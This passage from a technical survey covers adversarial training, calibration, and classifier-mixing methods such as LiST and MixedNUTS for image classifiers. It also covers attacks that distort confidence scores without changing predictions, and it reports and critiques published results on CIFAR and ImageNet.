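With ten classes, the true class's label is 1 for an unperturbed image, 0.41 when the perturbation is a tenth of the limit, and 0.20 when it is a fifth. From half the limit onwards, the label is practically 0.10, the same as for every other class.

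At test time, the system rejects any input it classifies with confidence below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that 99% of correctly classified clean images pass, which made it about 0.6 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. An attack fails if the system rejects the perturbed image, even if the predicted class is wrong. This is a weaker requirement than robust accuracy, which counts only correct predictions.

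The method trains the network to have almost no confidence in perturbed images, even those it could classify correctly, so despite its name it doesn't aim for calibration in the usual sense. Qin and colleagues measured its ECE on clean images as 2.4% for CIFAR-10, about the same as with ordinary training, and 8.0% for CIFAR-100, where ordinary training gave 6.1%. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, also found such networks more sensitive to perturbations that lower the confidence of correct predictions.

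### Results on unseen attacks

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on only one type of attack and tested them on several. Their error measure includes only test images that have at least one version within the attacker's reach that passes the threshold. It is the percentage of those images for which an attack found a misclassified version that passes. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. The standard network could also reject inputs.

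| Attack limit | SVHN, standard | SVHN, confidence-calibrated | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 per pixel (used in training) | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| 0.06 per pixel | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Euclidean length of 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Changes adding up to 24 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| 10 pixels | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
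| Any change to a three-pixel border | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

Confidence-calibrated training did much better than standard adversarial training on most unseen attacks, although not against larger pixel changes on CIFAR-10. It also reduced accuracy less. Without rejection, its error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for standard adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training.

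Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks, restarting several of them many times, and counted an image as broken if any run succeeded. On SVHN, the best single run reached an error of 23.6% against their network, while all runs combined reached 39.1%. Against the standard network, the two figures were much closer, at 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues took the larger gap as a sign that their network is harder to attack. It could also mean that the attacks often got stuck and that a better attack would find more errors.

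A later evaluation supports the second reading. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) ran a separate attack search for each wrong class and tried several step sizes. The table gives the percentage of images that the network accepts and classifies correctly when clean, and for which the attack finds no altered version that the network accepts and misclassifies. The last column is for standard adversarial training without rejection. MNIST contains handwritten digits.

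| Data and limit per pixel | Confidence-calibrated, earlier attack | Confidence-calibrated, stronger attack | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (used in training) | 88.5 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3 | 75.5 | 0.0 |
| SVHN, 0.03 (used in training) | 64.1 | 45.3 | 45.1 |
| SVHN, 0.06 | 62.3 | 9.1 | 11.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 (used in training) | 43.7 | 27.7 | 47.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.06 | 38.2 | 8.8 | 10.8 |

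The advantage over standard adversarial training remained on MNIST at the larger limit but disappeared on both sets of colour photographs. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the tests with other kinds of perturbation, such as changes to a few pixels, so the results for those perturbations still depend on the earlier attacks and may be too favourable.

Chen and colleagues also object that rejecting slightly altered inputs can cause problems. If a car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, for example, a person may have to step in. Changes of at most 0.02 per pixel were enough to make the confidence-calibrated network reject 99.3% of MNIST test images. This is unsurprising, because with a limit of 0.3, the training labels give the true class only 0.55 after a change of 0.02. When Chen and colleagues counted rejecting an image perturbed by up to 5% of the limit as a failure, their attacks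 on the confidence-calibrated network succeeded for every CIFAR-10 test image, compared with 50% for standard adversarial training with a confidence threshold.

Their own defence rejects images that are easy to attack. It runs a small attack on every incoming image and rejects the image if the predicted class changes. Adding this check to standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised the percentages in the last column from 47.6 to 56.7 and from 10.8 to 17.1. The check requires several extra passes through the network for every prediction.

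### Confidence in adversarially trained models

Adversarial training also affects confidence when it isn't designed to. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained models with ordinarily trained models of the same architectures. The ordinary models were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Under an attack that follows the model's gradients, they were even more confident in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones. The adversarially trained models were less confident in their errors on both clean and attacked images.

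The paper reports a mean ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.19 for the adversarially trained models and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. Under attack, the values are 0.27 and 0.68. These figures can't be the usual ECE, because an overconfident classifier's ECE can't exceed its error rate, and ordinary networks typically misclassify less than a tenth of CIFAR-10 images. The paper's definition includes variants that give more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, which may explain the high values.

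Adversarial training can worsen calibration on clean images, as measured by the usual expected calibration error (ECE). *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 4.7% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 7.7% for an adversarially trained one. Both were overconfident. Training on calibration attacks did no better, with an ECE of 8.3%. Grabinski and colleagues themselves note that adversarially trained models are not always better calibrated on clean data.

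Both findings can hold at once. Suppose an ordinary network is 95% accurate and always has a confidence of 0.99, which makes it overconfident by 4 points. An adversarially trained network is 85% accurate, with an average confidence of 0.96 when it is right and 0.70 when it is wrong. It is much less confident in its errors than the ordinary network, but its average confidence across all examples is 0.92, so it is overconfident by 7 points.

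Under the gradient-based attack, confidence separated correct predictions from errors in adversarially trained models but not in ordinary ones. Grabinski and colleagues found that the two kinds of model separated them about equally well on clean images, under natural corruptions and under a black-box attack based on random search. They suspect that adversarially trained models overfit to the kind of attack used in training.

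Higher robust accuracy doesn't guarantee better ranking either. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) tested many recent forms of adversarial training and found that several raised robust accuracy but made networks worse at ranking their predictions by uncertainty. A system that rejects its least certain predictions can then let confident errors through, even though the network makes fewer errors overall.

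In Sournac and colleagues' method, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the scores. For example, evidence of 6, 1 and 0 becomes 7, 2 and 1, giving scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Evidence of 69, 19 and 9 gives the same scores with ten times the total. During training, an attack searches for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the adjusted amounts, and the loss penalises that change. This protects both the scores and the total evidence. On CIFAR-10, the method gave a better combination of robust accuracy and ranking than earlier methods.

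### Calibrating by limiting sensitivity

Chiron and colleagues seek calibration and robustness together without using hard examples. Their method, Lipschitz scaling training (LiST), restricts how quickly the logits can change as the input changes. A network $f$ has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ if

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert_2$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$. Moving the input by a distance $d$ then changes the difference between any two logits by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,d$. If the highest logit exceeds the second-highest by $m$, no perturbation shorter than $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can change the predicted class. With logits (4, 2, 0) and $L = 10$, this guaranteed distance is 0.14.

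Temperature scaling can't increase the guaranteed distance. A temperature of 2 halves the difference between the logits from 2 to 1, but it also halves $L$ from 10 to 5. Changing $L$ during training can increase it, because the network then has to learn a different function. LiST uses the temperature to choose $L$:

1. Train for one pass through the data under the current limit $L$.
2. Fit a temperature $T$ on a held-out calibration set.
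3. Replace $L$ by $L/T$ and repeat until $L$ settles.
4. Fix $L$, add the calibration set to the training data and train further.

If $L$ is 10 and the fitted temperature is 1.25, the network is overconfident, and the new limit is 10/1.25 = 8. An underconfident network gets a looser limit. On CIFAR-10, searches from four starting values between 0.01 and 10 all ended near 35, within 3% of each other. The search has to happen during training because a tight limit also changes what the network learns. Temperature scaling on a finished network with $L = 1$ gave a limit of about 1.85, which is far too low.

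An optional offset in the loss subtracts a fixed amount from the true class's logit during training, which forces the network to separate the classes more widely. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The attack column covers perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, and the guarantee column covers lengths up to 0.14.

| Training | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Correct under attack | Guaranteed correct |
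|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 | none |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.0 | 7.7 | 61.9 | none |
| Fixed limit, $L = 1$ | 63.1 | 23.0 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| Fixed limit, $L = 32$ | 86.7 | 1.6 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| LiST | 86.6 | 0.8 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9 | 1.2 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

LiST has the best calibration, but standard adversarial training keeps more predictions correct under attack. Chiron and colleagues compared all methods without calibrating them afterwards. Temperature scaling would probably lower the adversarially trained network's ECE without changing any of its predictions, so the table doesn't show that LiST is better than adversarial training followed by calibration. That combination would still lack the guarantee. The share of predictions the guarantee covers is somewhat uncertain, because it covers only 25.8% in another CIFAR-10 experiment in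 the paper, with the same final $L$ and no offset.

The ECE values are for clean images, so they don't show whether the scores stay calibrated under attack. Calibration remained good on harder datasets, with an ECE of 1.6% on CIFAR-100 and 2.1% on Tiny ImageNet, but clean accuracy was low, at 57% and 43% respectively.

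## Reshaping a robust model's scores before mixing them

Adversarially trained networks usually classify fewer clean images correctly than ordinary ones, as they did in Chiron and colleagues' experiments. Averaging the scores of one network of each kind can recover some of the lost accuracy. The average depends on the size of each network's scores, so rescaling one network's scores can change the mixture's predictions without changing that network's own. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect to improve the mixture, reshaping the robust network's scores without changing either network.

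### When the robust model's answer survives

Let $h_k$ be the robust model's score for class $k$, $g_k$ the ordinary model's score, and $\alpha$ the robust model's weight. The mixed score is

$$f_k = (1-\alpha)\,g_k + \alpha\,h_k$$

Suppose the robust model still predicts the right class $y$ on an attacked image. In the worst case, the ordinary model gives a score of 1 to some wrong class $i$ and 0 to $y$. The right class then has a mixed score of $\alpha h_y$, and the wrong one has $(1-\alpha) + \alpha h_i$. The right class keeps its lead if

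$$h_y - h_i \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

This holds for every wrong class if the robust model's confidence margin is at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

For $\alpha = 0.8$, the margin needed is 0.25. If the robust model gives 0.55 to the right class and 0.25 to the wrong one, a margin of 0.30, the mixed scores are 0.44 and 0.40, and the mixture still picks the right class. If it gives them 0.50 and 0.30, a margin of only 0.20, the mixed scores are 0.40 and 0.44, and the mixture picks the wrong class. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the margin needed rises to 1, and for smaller $\alpha$ no margin is enough.

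In *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) prove this condition and show that no weaker one works without assumptions about the ordinary model. Their proof uses the fact that a score cannot exceed 1, so the ordinary model contributes at most $1-\alpha$ to a wrong class. They average scores instead of logits because an attacker could make a logit very large. In their experiment with two small CIFAR-10 networks, the mixture's accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to over 30% around $\alpha = 0.5$, about two thirds of the robust network's own.

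### Confidence when right and when wrong

The mixture needs the robust model to have large margins on attacked images it classifies correctly, and small margins on clean images it misclassifies, so that the ordinary model can outvote it on those clean images. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) measured the average margins of the same kind of network pair on CIFAR-10. They used a 20-step gradient-based attack and AutoAttack, a standard combination of three gradient-based attacks and one random search.

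| Images | Ordinary, right | Ordinary, wrong | Robust, right | Robust, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.982 | 0.698 | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| Gradient attack | 0.602 | 0.998 | 0.768 | 0.635 |
| AutoAttack | none right | 0.986 | 0.774 | 0.553 |

The robust model's average margin was 0.77 on attacked images it got right and 0.43 on clean images it got wrong. The medians were further apart, at 0.93 and 0.38. The ordinary model instead had larger margins on its errors under attack than on its correct predictions for clean images.

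The MixedNUTS paper finds that robust models trained in several ways on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are also more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Grabinski and colleagues saw signs that changing a robust network's activation function or downsampling method can raise its confidence in correct predictions while keeping its confidence in errors low. Such a network would work better in a mixture.

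### Learning the weight instead

Before MixedNUTS, Bai and colleagues tried to improve the mixture with adaptive smoothing, which gives each input its own weight $\alpha(x)$. A third network computes the weight from internal features of both models. Its design comes from a detector of adversarial inputs. They trained it on clean and attacked images, including some attacks designed to also push the weight towards the ordinary model.

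The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100 for each set of attacks used to train the third network. The ordinary model was 91.4% accurate on clean images.

| Attacks in training | Clean | Gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack that ignores the third network | 84.0 | 30.6 | 23.5 |
| Gradient attack on the whole mixture | 84.0 | 34.5 | 26.4 |
| Gradient-based parts of AutoAttack | 80.9 | 38.9 | 32.9 |
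| Robust model alone | 69.2 | 40.9 | 37.0 |

The weights were much less reliable against attacks stronger than those in training, but also giving AutoAttack the explicit goal of lowering the weight made little further difference. Bai and colleagues also report that the developers of OODRobustBench, a benchmark that includes attacks unlike those used in training, tested the mixture and found it more robust against such attacks than its robust component was.

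MixedNUTS needs no third network. It uses one weight for all inputs and relies on the robust model's reshaped scores to separate the inputs.

### Reshaping the logits

MixedNUTS first replaces the ordinary model's scores with 1 for its predicted class and 0 for all others, which is temperature scaling with a temperature of zero. This does little harm under attack, where the ordinary model's margins are already close to 1, and it strengthens correct but low-confidence predictions on clean images. The mixture then always predicts one of the two models' classes. It picks the robust model's class if the robust model scores that class at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ higher than the ordinary model's class, and otherwise it picks the ordinary model's class.

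The robust model's logits go through four steps:

1. Standardise the logits of each input to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Add a constant $c$, usually negative, and apply a clamping function called GELU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero.
3. Raise the size of each result to a power $p$, keeping its sign.
4. Multiply by a scale $s$ and apply the softmax.

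Standardising alone can change which of two inputs has the larger margin. The logits (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.0, −2.0) give margins of 0.03 and 0.05 before standardising, and 0.51 and 0.03 after. In the second input, two classes have similar logits and the third is far lower, a pattern that Bai and colleagues expect to be more common when the prediction is wrong.

The fitted values for CIFAR-100 were $s = 0.612$, $p = 3.57$, $c = -2.14$ and $\alpha = 0.986$. With this $\alpha$, the robust model needs a margin of only 0.014. Suppose its highest standardised logit is 5 and the other 99 are at most 2. Steps 2 to 4 change the 5 to about 26 and the others to almost zero, so the softmax gives the top class a score of almost 1. If the two highest logits are 3.2 and 3.0 instead, they become 0.43 and 0.16. The other 98 are close to zero, so the softmax gives the top two classes scores of only 0.015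 and 0.012. The margin is 0.004, so the mixture gives the ordinary model's answer, even though that model's weight is only 0.014.

### Fitting the transformation to two hard sets

The fitting algorithm uses two sets of hard examples: clean images that the robust model gets wrong, and attacked images that it still gets right. Standard AutoAttack does not return a perturbation when it fails to change the prediction, so Bai and colleagues modified its two main gradient-based parts to record the margin at every step and return the perturbation with the smallest margin.

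The algorithm takes a labelled set of images, 1,000 by default, and a target $\beta$, the share of the robust model's correct predictions under attack that the mixture should keep:

1. Run the robust model on the clean images and save the standardised logits of those it gets wrong.
2. Attack the robust model on the same images, and save the standardised logits of those it gets right even at the smallest margin found.
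3. For each combination of $s$, $p$ and $c$ on a grid, reshape the attacked logits and find the threshold that a share $\beta$ of their margins reaches.
4. Reshape the logits of the clean errors and compute the share whose margins also reach this threshold.
5. Choose the combination for which this share is smallest, and set $\alpha = 1/(1+\text{threshold})$.

For example, suppose the second set has 200 attacked images and $\beta$ is 98.5%. Up to three of them may then fall below the threshold. If the fourth-smallest margin is 0.25, this becomes the threshold and $\alpha$ is 0.8. If half of the clean errors have margins below 0.25, the ordinary model could correct that half.

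This is a ranking problem. The algorithm searches for the lowest false-positive rate at a fixed true-positive rate, where the positives are attacked images that the model still classifies correctly and the negatives are clean images that it misclassifies. The transformation can reorder the inputs because it uses all the logits, whereas a strictly increasing function of the margin alone would preserve the ranking.

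A laptop can search the grid's 512 combinations in under ten seconds. On one graphics processor, the attack takes about an hour for 1,000 CIFAR-100 images and almost three hours for 1,000 ImageNet images. The attack needs to run only once, even if the user later chooses a different $\beta$.

### What the theorems assume and prove

Two theorems connect this search to the actual goal, which is the highest clean accuracy at a required robust accuracy.

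The first assumes that reshaping never changes the robust model's predicted class. Under that assumption, the mixing condition implies that the mixture's robust accuracy is at least $\beta$ times the robust model's. If the robust model is right on 42.67% of attacked images and $\beta$ is 98.5%, the mixture should be right on at least 42.0%. The assumption can fail because GELU is not strictly increasing below zero, but reshaping changed the robust models' clean accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points.

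The second theorem says that minimising the share of clean errors above the threshold maximises the mixture's clean accuracy. It makes two assumptions:

- The ordinary model is right on every clean image that the robust model gets right.
- The robust model's margin on its clean errors is independent of whether the ordinary model gets those images right.

Independence is doubtful, since if one model misclassifies an image, the other may well misclassify it too. For cases where independence fails, Bai and colleagues suggest counting only the errors that the ordinary model can correct, but this requires repeating the search for each new ordinary model.

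The proof also has a gap, because it treats a small margin over the runner-up in the robust model's scores as enough for the ordinary model to correct an error. Correction depends instead on the robust model's lead over the true class. Suppose the robust model gives 0.50 to a wrong class, 0.45 to another wrong class and 0.05 to the true one. The margin is 0.05, below the threshold of 0.25 for $\alpha = 0.8$. Even if the ordinary model gives the true class a score of 1, the mixed scores are 0.40 for the first class and 0.24 for the true one, so the error remains. The theorem is exact only when the true class is the runner-up.

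On CIFAR-100 the theory still predicts the gain well. The search left 50% of the clean errors below the threshold, and the ordinary model is 16.2 points more accurate than the robust one. Under the theorem's assumptions, the mixture should gain half of that, or 8.1 points, and it gained 7.9.

### Results on clean and attacked images

For each dataset, Bai and colleagues paired the most robust model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with a highly accurate ordinary model. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attacked images come from versions of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture, which could change each pixel by at most 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet, the leaderboard's usual limits. The ordinary models got every attacked image wrong.

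| Data | Ordinary, clean | Robust, clean | MixedNUTS, clean | Robust, attacked | MixedNUTS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50 | 93.27 | 95.19 | 71.07 | 69.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 | 75.22 | 83.08 | 42.67 | 41.80 |
| ImageNet | 86.18 | 78.92 | 81.48 | 59.56 | 58.50 |

The mixture had its best trade-off on CIFAR-100, where it gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it gained 1.92 points and lost 1.36. The robust model there was already 93% accurate, so clean accuracy had less room to improve.

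The mixture kept about 98% of the robust model's correct answers under attack on all three datasets, slightly less than the targets of 98.5% for CIFAR and 99% for ImageNet. One likely reason is that the search attacks the robust model before its scores are reshaped. When Bai and colleagues attacked the reshaped CIFAR-100 model instead and recomputed the threshold for the same $\beta$, 66.7% of the clean errors reached it, up from 50.0%. An attacker could therefore find smaller margins than the original search did.

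With the same two CIFAR-100 models, adaptive smoothing gained 9.99 points of clean accuracy and lost 3.95 points of robust accuracy. MixedNUTS lost far less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained, but this comparison exaggerates its advantage because the two methods balanced clean and robust accuracy differently. When Bai and colleagues fitted MixedNUTS to only 100 images and tested it on 1,000, its accuracy was 85.1% on clean images and 39.5% under attack. Adaptive smoothing did similarly on the full test set, at 85.2% and 38.7%. MixedNUTS is still simpler because it has no third network to train.

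Running two models also takes more computation. MixedNUTS needed about 25% more than its robust model alone on CIFAR-10, but twice as much on ImageNet. A larger robust model might use the extra computation better, so Bai and colleagues trained one for CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy. The larger model did no better than the original, though they had not retuned the training for its size.

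### Which parts of the method matter

Most of the gain comes from reshaping the robust model's scores. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, a mixture without reshaping reached 77.6% accuracy on clean images and 39.9% under attack. Applying GELU alone gave 77.9% and 40.4%, while the full transformation gave 82.8% and 41.6%. Setting the ordinary model's temperature to 0 instead of 1 only raised accuracy under attack from 41.3% to 41.6%, a difference of three images.

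The clamping function contributed little to the separation. On CIFAR-100, 50.4% of the clean errors reached the threshold without it, and 50.0% did with GELU. But without clamping, the search returned a power of 10.5 instead of 3.57, which could cause numerical problems.

Fitting to 300 images worked about as well as fitting to 1,000. The CIFAR models were slightly more accurate on images outside the fitting set than on those in it, so they did not overfit. The ImageNet model's accuracy under attack was 60.8% on the fitting images and 57.9% on the others. This gap may be due to chance, since there were only 1,000 fitting images.

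Bai and colleagues suggest that a user who cannot compute a robust model's gradients could borrow $s$, $p$ and $c$ from a similar model. Three CIFAR-10 models had nearly the same best values, which supports this. However, the shared values of $s = 5$ and $c = -1.1$ are at the edge of the search grid, as is the power of 4 shared by two of the models. The grid's limits may therefore explain some of the agreement, and better values may lie outside the grid.

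### Attacks designed for the mixture

The transformation makes gradient-based attacks on the mixture harder, but it doesn't necessarily make the mixture more robust. Scores of exactly 0 and 1 have no useful gradient, and GELU is almost flat for many logits. Bai and colleagues therefore built a smooth substitute and used its gradients in their attacks. The substitute uses the ordinary model's original scores and gives nine tenths of the robust model's weight to that model's scores before reshaping. An attack counts as successful only if the resulting image fools the real mixture.

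On CIFAR-100, these attacks reduced accuracy to 41.80%. When the attacks had to go through the full transformation, the measured accuracy was 42.97%, higher than the robust model's alone. AutoAttack's random search then found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient-based attacks had missed, compared with none under the nine-tenths bypass.

A second version of the attack used the real mixture's outputs and took only its gradients from the substitute. The mixture's accuracy was slightly higher under this attack, at 70.08%, 41.91% and 58.62% on the three datasets. The similar results make a large hidden weakness less likely, but both attacks rely on the same substitute. An attacker who knows how the mixture works could aim more specifically to fool the ordinary model and push the robust model's reshaped margin just below the threshold. Bai and colleagues found smaller margins when they attacked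 the reshaped model, which suggests that such an attack is worth trying.

### Scores fitted for accuracy

Bai and colleagues say that they adjust confidence to improve performance, whereas most research on calibration is about uncertainty. Their fitting procedure does not reward scores for matching observed frequencies, and they do not report calibration error.

The CIFAR-100 example shows how far the scores can be from probabilities. When the robust model's top two reshaped scores were 0.015 and 0.012, the mixture chose the ordinary model's answer. If that answer is one of the other 98 classes, its mixed score is 0.014 + 0.986 × 0.010 = 0.024. A user who read this score as a probability would expect the prediction to be wrong 98% of the time. Yet under the theorem's assumptions, the ordinary model is right on about 65% of the clean images that the robust model gets wrong.

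Someone who needs probabilities could fit a calibrator to the mixture's output. The gains in accuracy would remain as long as the calibrator preserves the order of the classes. But a calibrator that uses only the score would still depend on an assumption about what share of inputs are attacked.

### Training for a larger margin

Training can also give a robust model larger margins. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, do this for models in which a router chooses which of several expert networks to use for each input. They mix an ordinary model of this kind with a robust one. Their guarantee for the mixture builds on the earlier work on adaptive smoothing and grows with the robust model's margin.

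Their joint training alternates between training the robust model on attacked images and training both models to make the mixture accurate on clean images. The second update should also widen the robust model's margin. The table compares this with mixing two separately trained models. Both mixtures use $\alpha = 0.7$, where the robust model needs a margin of 0.43. Values are percentages of images the mixture classifies correctly.

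| Data and training | Clean | Gradient attack on the mixture | AutoAttack on the mixture | AutoAttack on the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, separate | 89.8 | 67.8 | 33.6 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, joint | 92.3 | 74.6 | 54.6 | 45.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, separate | 80.7 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 26.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, joint | 84.9 | 57.4 | 52.9 | 28.8 |

Joint training improved every result, but the mixtures are less robust than they appear when the whole mixture is attacked. In every row, images designed to fool only the ordinary model lowered the mixture's accuracy the most. An attacker can use those images, so the separately trained CIFAR-10 mixture has a robust accuracy of at most 14.3%, even though its accuracy was 67.8% under the gradient attack on the whole mixture. On Tiny ImageNet, joint training raised this upper limit by only two points.

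## Attacks that change the confidence and not the answer

Robust accuracy measures how many answers stay correct under attack, so it cannot detect an attack that changes the confidence scores but not the answers. Such an attack still does harm when someone acts on the scores. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a lender that grants loans to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker could raise the model's confidence for applicants it wrongly predicts will repay, and lower it for those it correctly predicts will repay. The lender would then make more bad loans, even though the model's accuracy would be unchanged.

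### Reversing the ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv's Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) perturbs one image at a time and needs its true label:

1. Find out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the confidence in the predicted class.
2. If the prediction is right, move every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it.
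3. If the predicted class is still the same, keep the altered image. Otherwise halve $\epsilon$ and try again, up to 15 times, and return the original image if every attempt fails.

A white-box attacker computes the directions from the target network. In the black-box version, the attacker computes them from ten other networks and queries the target only for its predicted class.

The main measure of damage is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). It comes from selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The AURC is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Suppose a classifier gets four of five inputs right and gives its one error the lowest confidence. As the threshold falls and it answers one, two, three,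 four and then five inputs, the selective risk is 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.20, so the AURC is 0.04. If the error has the highest confidence instead, the risks are 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20, and the AURC rises to 0.46 even though accuracy is still 80%.

For a large test set with error rate $e$, a random ranking has an AURC of about $e$. In the worst ranking, all the errors come first, so the risk is 1 up to a coverage of $e$ and $e/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The average is then

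$$e + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{c}\,dc = e\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{e}\right)$$

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a ResNet-50 that is 76.01% accurate on ImageNet. At that accuracy, a random ranking has an AURC of 0.24 and the worst ranking has an AURC of 0.58. For their EfficientNetB0, which is 77.67% accurate, the values are 0.22 and 0.56. The table shows the effect of ACE on both networks, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Accuracy did not change in any row.

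| Attack and largest change per pixel | ResNet-50, Brier | ResNet-50, AURC | EfficientNetB0, Brier | EfficientNetB0, AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.336 | 0.070 | 0.322 | 0.069 |
| Black-box, 0.0005 | 0.474 | 0.142 | 0.342 | 0.079 |
| Black-box, 0.005 | 0.652 | 0.437 | 0.470 | 0.185 |
| White-box, 0.0005 | 0.562 | 0.269 | 0.516 | 0.292 |
| White-box, 0.005 | 0.718 | 0.555 | 0.815 | 0.553 |

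With white-box access and a limit of 0.005, the attack produced nearly the worst possible ranking. Almost all of the highest-confidence 20% of EfficientNetB0's predictions were wrong.

The black-box result for ResNet-50 at 0.0005 is less typical. The ten networks that supplied the directions were also ResNet-50s, which probably made the attack transfer unusually well. The same attack raised the Brier score by only 0.02 to 0.03 for the other four networks that Galil and El-Yaniv tested. Saving the altered image as an ordinary image file would also round away a change of 0.0005, because these files store 256 levels per colour, about 0.004 apart. A change of 0.005 is slightly more than one level and could survive.

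More elaborate confidence estimates failed too. SelectiveNet, a network trained to decide which inputs to reject, had an error rate of 0.67% on the CIFAR-10 images it accepted, and the attack raised this to 8.3%. Ensembles were more robust to small perturbations. With white-box access and a perturbation limit of 0.0005, the AURC rose to 0.134 for ten averaged ResNet-50s, half the value for a single ResNet-50. At a limit of 0.005, the ensemble's AURC rose to 0.511 and most of its advantage was gone.

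Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection, but their figures show some protection at the smaller perturbation limit. Under the white-box attack at 0.0005, an EfficientNetB0 trained with adversarial examples had an AURC of 0.145, compared with 0.292 for the ordinarily trained model. At 0.005, it did no better than the ordinarily trained model.

The attack needs true labels, which limits its large-scale use, since an attacker who knows the right answers may not need the model. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the attacker could use a second accurate model in place of true labels, or could raise confidence for one class and lower it for another, as someone trying to harm the lender might.

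### Four calibration attacks

ACE mainly targets how confidence ranks predictions. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) study how far an attacker can move confidence away from observed accuracy. They define four attacks, all of which must leave the predicted class unchanged.

| Attack | What it minimises | When it stops | Needs true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | The confidence margin | Margin below 0.01 | No |
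| Overconfidence | 1 minus the confidence | Confidence above 0.99 | No |
| Maximum miscalibration | The margin if the prediction is right, 1 minus the confidence if it is wrong | The matching limit above | Yes |
| Random confidence | Whichever of the two moves the confidence towards a random target between $1/K$ and 1 | Target reached, or the matching limit above | No |

The main version is a black-box attack that needs only the network's scores. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change only if it lowers the quantity in the table and preserves the predicted class. It stops after 1,000 attempts. No pixel may change by more than 0.05, which is about 13 of the 256 levels in an image file.

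Obadinma and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects in 101 classes) and German traffic signs. They attacked 500 test images from each dataset. The table shows the ECE, computed with 15 bins and averaged over three training runs.

| Data and network | Accuracy | Before | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
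| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-50 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-50 | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| Caltech-101, transformer | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| Traffic signs, transformer | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

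The ECE is a poor guide to the harm the overconfidence attack does here. The attack even lowered the ECE in four of the six cases, because those networks were underconfident to begin with and raising every confidence brought the average closer to the accuracy. If a network is right 97% of the time, giving every prediction a confidence of 1 produces an ECE of only 0.03, but nobody can then use the confidence to find the 3% that are wrong.

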